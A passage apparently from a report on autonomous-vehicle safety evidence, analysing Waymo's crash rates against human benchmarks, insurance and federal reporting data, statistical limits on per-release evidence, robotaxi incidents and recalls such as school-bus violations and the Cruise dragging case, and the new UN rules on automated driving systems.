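The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types and compared the rate of each with human crash rates from state records. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

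The same pattern appears in the longer record. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The smallest reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, which numbered 88 instead of the expected 169 and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How the human benchmark is built

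Human drivers' crash rates should be measured in crashed vehicles per mile when they are compared with a robotaxi fleet's, because the fleet's rate is calculated from the number of its own vehicles that crash. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet whose vehicles crashed as often as human-driven ones would look about 1.7 times as dangerous if it were compared with the lower figure.

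Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles so far. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. According to a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for them. It doesn't adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those two comparisons.

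These choices matter more in some cities than in others. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a simpler benchmark. They also excluded freeways, but they covered each whole urban area and did not correct for under-reporting. The third column below shows their rates after the 32% correction. All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

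| City | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues | The same rate, corrected | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Under-reporting is enough to explain the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it leaves a factor of 3.6 unexplained. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the busy streets its cars use.

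Waymo's approach is the better match for its driving, but its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. Against the uncorrected IIHS rate, the reduction would be 47%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-recorded injuries in the IIHS rate. Even so, Waymo's rate is lower in all four cities. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size.

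Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count uninvolved vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and the two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison leaves that crash out, even if the robotaxi caused it.

### Independent analyses

Teoh and colleagues started with 977 separate incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. After they removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or happened under manual control, 736 remained. They judged 22% of these at least possibly reportable.

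Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes.

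Smaller categories are uncertain for the same reason. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists in this sample, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the 95% range runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times it. This result neither confirms nor contradicts Waymo's later figure of 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

The "reasonable person" test is subjective. Teoh and colleagues consider it conservative because the reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they were sure were reportable. But the reports also mention it in 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable, or about 92 crashes. Counting all of these would raise the total by 58%. If Waymo's driverless count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about half the human rate.

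Their analysis isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied both the mileage and the descriptions of its own crashes. Such descriptions can affect how a crash is classified. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model classify crashes from the companies' narratives, then compared the results with the standard fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. In 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the narrative didn't mention the agency and the model classified the crash as not reportable.

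Jang's main analysis compares the mix of crashes rather than their rate, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers every company that files federal reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers', and single-vehicle crashes were also a much smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. These figures don't measure how often the cars crash, so a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often.

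Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of 64 had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good response, because empty cars make each crash less harmful but cannot explain why there are so many fewer violent crashes.

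### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury.

In a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's property claims were 88% lower than those of human drivers and its injury claims were 92% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer brakes and driver assistance therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

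Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault, since people usually claim against the driver they blame. But Waymo took part in the research. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still asks for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims. Its members would need this data before pricing automated miles differently from human ones.

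### Is the average driver a high enough bar?

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low" while reporting that Waymo had passed it. Teoh and colleagues partly agree. They write that beating the human crash rate, which includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, does not make a fleet "safe".

Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. It uses NIEON, a model of such a driver, in the collision tests it runs before a release. The size of the difference also partly answers the objection, because attentive drivers would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo's pooled rate.

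The limited range of driving conditions is a more serious problem. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". A safety case for driving on freeways or in snow would need other evidence.

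Robotaxis could also add traffic, partly by driving empty between passengers. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. The threshold is actually higher. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### The federal reporting order

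Apart from the insurance work, all the American crash studies of driverless fleets described here rely on reports filed under the Standing General Order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued the order in 2021 to find defects. Companies must report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as driverless cars.

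At first, companies operating driverless cars had to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage for reporting minor crashes, close to those at which human drivers must call the police. Counts of minor crashes from before and after that date are not comparable. The change matters less for Waymo's main results, because companies still have to report injuries and airbag deployments.

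The most important omission from the crash data is mileage, which NHTSA doesn't require companies to report. Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Companies had also redacted parts of nearly all the crash narratives that Teoh and colleagues read, and had blanked some out completely. Several companies may report the same crash, so the researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents by hand.

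Companies also fill in other fields differently. When nobody is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in the 2021–2024 files therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor guide to severity, because companies tow automated cars that can no longer drive themselves, however light the damage. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed.

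Data reported under the order show little about how safe other fleets are, because incident rates can't be calculated without the miles each fleet drove. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, reported 141 of the 736 incidents in the IIHS sample. Of those, 35% were possibly serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Zoox reported 53 incidents, ten of which may have been that serious.

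*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared human Uber drivers, supervised test cars and the driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco alone, using mileage that companies had given to California's regulators. At the time, there were only about a million driverless miles to analyse for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise.

Tesla's record is shorter still. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), citing Electrek, reported that the company had about 380,000 driverless miles in late July 2026. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla had had none, that could not rule out a crash rate nearly twice the human rate. Crash counts at that point could not have settled whether Tesla's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

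### Deaths need more miles than injuries

That limit on Tesla's rate comes from a simple rule. Suppose events happen independently at a constant rate r per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is then:

P(no events) = e^(−rN)

If events occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate after N miles without an event is about 3/N. For example, the 3.8 million miles without a bodily-injury claim in Swiss Re's study give an upper limit of about 0.8 claims per million miles.

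In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. At NHTSA's 2024 estimate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need 250 million. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace they would cover 250 million in 15 months.

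For a city robotaxi, local figures are more relevant. On the streets and in the years the IIHS study covered, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in each crash. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

Waymo's published total combines fatal and serious-injury crashes. It implies only about three such crashes, so at most about three could have been fatal. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance.

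| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Clearly below the human figure of 6.0? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 4.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 6.3 | No |
| 3 | 7.8 | No |

Human drivers probably have a lower rate of fatal crashes on the slower streets where Waymo operates than the IIHS average, which would make the human benchmark harder for Waymo to beat. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The IIHS sample contains no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence, because a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

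The evidence on serious injuries is far stronger. Even the upper limit for three crashes, 7.8, is a small fraction of the 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo can classify a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the count may rise a little. It would have to rise a great deal to change the conclusion.

Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because similar crashes cause both. A rare fault that usually kills would be an exception. For example, a car might fail to detect a cable at windscreen height once in 100 million miles, which would barely affect the injury rate but could substantially increase deaths.

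### Whether old miles count for a new student

Every figure so far combines data from several versions of Waymo's driving software, because the company keeps retraining it. If 200 million miles were split equally among 20 releases, each release would have 10 million.

| Outcome | Crashes expected in 10 million miles, human drivers | Crashes expected at Waymo's pooled rate | Could one release show that it is better? |
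|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 38 | 7 | Yes |
| Airbag deployment | 16 | 3 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 2.1 | 0.1 | No, even with none |
| Fatal crash | 0.2 | Not published | No, even with none |

Waymo defends pooling by arguing that dividing the miles weakens the statistics, that researchers routinely combine data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles dominate its total because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for a city that wants to know how robotaxis have affected safety on its roads. But a safety case has to support a claim about the release that is about to go on the road, and Waymo agrees that the evidence for that claim must come from its release process rather than the crash record.

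Waymo's rate of airbag crashes has roughly halved. An example on Waymo's page uses 34 such crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The latest total implies about 80 in 271.3 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the most recent 200 million, or 0.23 per million. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but a different mix of cities or changes in the counting rules may have contributed.

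A drop in safety would be hard to see in the pooled crash rate. Suppose a fleet has driven 190 million miles at 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, and a new student model then drives 10 million miles at twice that rate. The pooled rate rises only from 0.29 to 0.30.

The old miles are still useful evidence, though, if the new student drives much like its predecessor. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian methods for such cases. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate before the car drives any new miles. Few engineers could defend one in detail. The conservative methods require only one or two beliefs that engineers can defend, then assume the least favourable distribution that fits them.

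Suppose the company has confidence θ that the new student's rate of serious crashes is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a higher limit p. After N miles without a serious crash, its confidence is at least:

Confidence = θ·e^(−εN) / (θ·e^(−εN) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pN))

In the worst case, the good possibility lies exactly at ε and the bad one just above p, where it is hardest to detect.

The old miles enter the calculation through θ. For example, they might leave the company 99% sure that the old student had at most 0.04 serious crashes per million miles. Three crashes in 271 million miles would roughly support this if one release had driven all those miles. If the company is also 90% sure that the new student is no worse, it can be at least 89% sure that the new student meets the same limit, because the 1% and 10% doubts add up to at most 11%.

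With p set to the human benchmark of 0.21, the company would then need the following distances without a serious crash to reach 95% confidence:

| Confidence that the new student is no worse | Miles needed without a serious crash |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 million |
| 90% | 5.0 million |
| 80% | 9.5 million |
| 50% | 17.6 million |
| Old miles ignored, 3/N rule | 14.3 million |

Strong evidence of continuity can therefore replace millions of miles of driving. At 50%, the old record is useless, and the pessimistic assumptions make the result slightly worse than starting again. A serious crash during the new miles would also sharply reduce confidence.

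The argument depends on the evidence for the 90% figure. Side-by-side tests of both students, shadow running and supervised driving can all support it, provided the cars, the ODD and the onboard validation layer stay the same. A good result in simulation adds less if the simulator and the critic share the new student's gaps. The figure should be lower for a student of a new teacher or one moving to a new city. Insurers face the same problem when a fleet expands, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* adapts a standard insurance tool, credibility weighting, to it. The insurer blends the fleet's own claims record with a broader benchmark and gives the fleet's record more weight as relevant miles accumulate.

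Waymo could make outside checks much easier by publishing crashes and miles for each release. Its downloads give the day of each crash but not the mileage of each software version. At about 17 million miles a month, a release that stayed on the whole fleet for three months would cover about 50 million miles. If it had one serious crash, the 95% upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be about 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human rate. Even 50 million miles without a death would be too few to judge its death rate, so the safety case for any single student would still need evidence from its predecessors and from tests before its release.

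## What recalls and investigations reveal

Crash statistics don't include a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Bus cameras, bystanders' videos and regulators' files reveal such failures, often in far more detail than a crash rate does.

One well-documented incident can disprove a claim in a safety case. If a company claims that its cars always wait for a school bus with flashing red lights, a single video of a car driving past disproves it. To test a claim that they wait in 99.9% of encounters, someone would also need to count the encounters.

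In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company may have installed before it files. NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation of a suspected defect, and later a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus near children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents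 had probably happened before.

In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

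On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles because a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

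The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, so Waymo's checks had missed the fault. Perhaps no test made the car wait at a bus long enough for the two functions to conflict, or perhaps a simulation gave the wrong result. Waymo has not disclosed which.

Waymo's explanation also doesn't account for all the violations. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 Austin violations had another cause, unless some citations had not yet reached it. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many incidents the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. A fault that made waiting cars set off too early is very unlikely to explain those incidents.

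### What happened after the fix

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to reassure it. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it and the cars involved may not have had it yet.

Later violations are harder to explain. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation by 1 December. A photograph in Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) shows Waymo testing its software on the district's buses in December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. Allowing for holidays, the rate was about one per school week after the fix, compared with 1.5 before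 it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The incident on 12 January 2026 involved a remote agent as well as the software. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. It reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

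This car asked for help when it was unsure, but a safety case that relies on remote staff also needs evidence that their answers are right. Waymo's November fix kept the car from giving too much priority to getting out of the way, but it would not correct a wrong answer from a remote agent. The claim that Waymo had removed one software fault could therefore be true even though the broader claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses was still false.

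On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported that the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query, still open in early December, is not a finding that the fix failed.

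Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had made them less frequent. About 13 school weeks passed between the faulty release and the end of the fix's installation, and about 35 more passed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers both periods in full, the weekly number of incidents could have fallen by 60% and most would still have come in the second period. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the change.

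Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This does not prove that the violations stopped, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools were closed for part of that period. If the violations did stop in March, most of the incidents NHTSA identified after the fix must have happened within about four months of it, which would suggest that the fix did little at first and that later changes worked better.

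The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars meet is also missing. Education Week (2026) quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. He did not specify how many of those buses had their stop arms out. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with a violation rate of roughly 1% among human drivers, but a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's Austin cars would have a failure rate of 1% if they met 150 stopped buses a week, and 0.1% if they met 1,500. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each vehicle had met.

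The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its ODD until it could prove that it had solved the problem. He calls the incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument, which goes too far if he means the whole argument, because the low rate of serious injuries is separate evidence. But his case on school buses is strong, because the violations had continued after an earlier fix and Waymo needed more than its own confidence to show that the problem was solved.

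### Closed freeway lanes

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In response, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) by restricting freeway driving until it had improved how the cars get information about closures and respond to them.

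On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It attributed the events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the remedy when it reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA (2026). It began installing the updated software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

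The safety case had a gap in its scenarios, and the first response closed only part of it. Better information about planned closures helps a car avoid ramps listed as closed, but the car must also recognise cones it meets without warning. The final remedy covers both and, as a fallback, makes the car slow down if it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Seven cars making a similar mistake on one day also weakens the usual assumption in crash-rate formulas that events are independent. Every car in the fleet runs the same driving software, so if the software mishandles one road layout, every car that arrives there can fail. A fleet may therefore go a long time without a failure and then have several within hours.

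### The San Francisco blackout

Three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo's remote help failed in another way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

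At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to move it after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic.

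The mistaken assumption was that remote staff would always answer promptly. An average day is a poor test of this, because a blackout makes many cars request help at once. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and each new request takes two minutes to reach an agent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often.

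Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for its rulemaking. A stationary car is unlikely to injure its own passengers, but it can delay an ambulance. Waymo declined to speculate about the effect on emergency services, although it knew that emergency workers had moved two cars themselves.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

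Waymo said the car's reduction in speed before the impact demonstrated its safety benefit. The reduction is evidence about the car's emergency response, but NHTSA is also investigating what happened before that response, including whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school.

Suppose a child steps out 8 metres ahead and a car starts braking half a second later, at 7 m/s². From 15 mph, the car stops in about 6.6 metres. From 25 mph, it hits the child at about 21 mph, and even instant braking would not stop it in time. Waymo's comparison of its system with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, may not capture this effect because both started the reconstructed crashes at the same speed.

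The collision alone does not disprove any claim, since a careful human might also have hit a child who ran out from behind a car. NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had driven through school zones and how the cars recognise those zones, but the public copy of Waymo's response includes only the questions, not the answers.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened. Cruise had handled a worse crash very differently.

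On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had therefore pulled the car out of traffic instead of keeping it where it was.

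Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, but it is dangerous if the car does not know where the person it hit has gone. A safety case that covers only the moments before an impact would miss this hazard, as would tests that end at first contact.

Cruise then lost the trust of its regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but internet problems had interrupted the playback and staff had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

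Nearly all the evidence in a safety case comes from the company seeking approval. If that company's report of a crash leaves out the worst part, a regulator has reason to doubt its test results and mileage figures too, even if they are accurate.

### Was a learned model at fault?

The public files on these cases do not show whether a learned model was at fault. In the school bus recall, Waymo blames a change in how its software predicts other road users' intentions, but its filing does not mention a teacher, a student or distillation. Waymo's foundation model does this kind of prediction, so a newly trained student could have caused the problem, but so could a change to conventional code that uses the predictions. Koopman suggests a link to a major change towards end-to-end learning, but calls this speculation.

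Even so, the recall shows that miles driven on earlier releases do not guarantee that a new one is safe. Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and the faulty release followed in August.

For each incident, NHTSA requested the software version and a video showing the scene, the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, which could help locate the fault. The fault lies in perception if the software never registered the bus's flashing lights, and in prediction if it registered them but predicted that the bus was about to leave. Waymo could then run the teacher model on the same sensor data. If the teacher waits for the bus and the student drives on, the student failed to learn the right behaviour or lost it in later training. If both drive on, the student may have inherited the fault, and a new student of the same teacher could have it too.

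## What companies must file with regulators

NHTSA requested those videos and software versions after Waymo's cars had passed the school buses. Regulators in several countries now want to examine a company's safety case before it removes the driver. How much protection this offers depends on who reads the case, how much of it outsiders can see, whether the review covers the teacher model and its training data, and whether a newly trained student model must be reviewed again.

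### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty. Their technical requirements largely match, and both cover systems at Level 3 and above.

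There are two texts because countries admit vehicles to the market differently. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, a system called type approval. R185 is written for these countries. It binds those that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 treaty, whose regulations are templates that each country may turn into national law.

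R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft in a notice dated 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, R185 will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect at once. A country that objects in time is not bound even if the regulation passes. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new framework would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for R185.

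The June vote established the global technical regulation. Twelve parties supported it, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote did not change any national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 treaty, each country is expected to start incorporating the text and to give written notice if it decides it cannot.

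### What the UN rules ask for

A company first needs a safety management system, the procedures by which it keeps its vehicles safe from early development until after their release. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft global text, this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. In the safety case, the company then argues that a particular automated driving system (ADS) is safe within a stated operational design domain (ODD), including its geographic limits, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

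The rules set no maximum crash rate. They require the automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also impose general duties, such as not causing a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

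OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and European parts suppliers, welcomed this approach because it leaves room for new technology. A fixed set of tests would also be easy to train for. But Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. At 50 km/h, a simulated driver who reacts half a second later travels another seven metres before braking, so the result can depend on which model of a "careful" driver the ADS is compared with.

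Scenario coverage raises a similar problem. Foretellix quotes a paragraph that requires the company to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The company therefore proposes its own target, and the authority decides whether it is reasonable. As described earlier, a company can raise its coverage score by adding a category. The European Commission has proposed guidance that would make this harder. The Commission lists four things to consider together (the operating environment, the car's competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules) and acknowledges that none is enough alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under this guidance, complete coverage of motorway manoeuvres would not make up for missing tests in rain.

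Foretellix also tells its customers that miles driven are not evidence under R185, which goes too far. The paragraphs it quotes require the authority to assess simulation, track tests and real-world driving together. Mileage alone is weak evidence, but a record of what the car encountered and how it responded can fill gaps left by simulation.

After release, the company must keep monitoring its vehicles. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data. According to Sidley, the company must supply this data in standard formats, along with any information needed to interpret it. If the driving system is a learned model, the data could show that the car stopped for a school bus and then set off again,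 but not necessarily why.

### Can a regulator trust the simulator?

The UN rules allow simulation as evidence if the company can show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. The authority judges whether the tools suit the claim, and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The rules do not mandate any technology, so a company may use a generative world model or a conventional simulator. Evidence such as Waymo's track comparisons and Waabi's paired drives, described earlier, could establish credibility, but only for the types of scene it covers.

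The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal for choosing them. Under the proposal, the assessor may draw scenarios from the company's description of the system, its safety concept and the claims in its safety case. The tests may be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulation tools can do.

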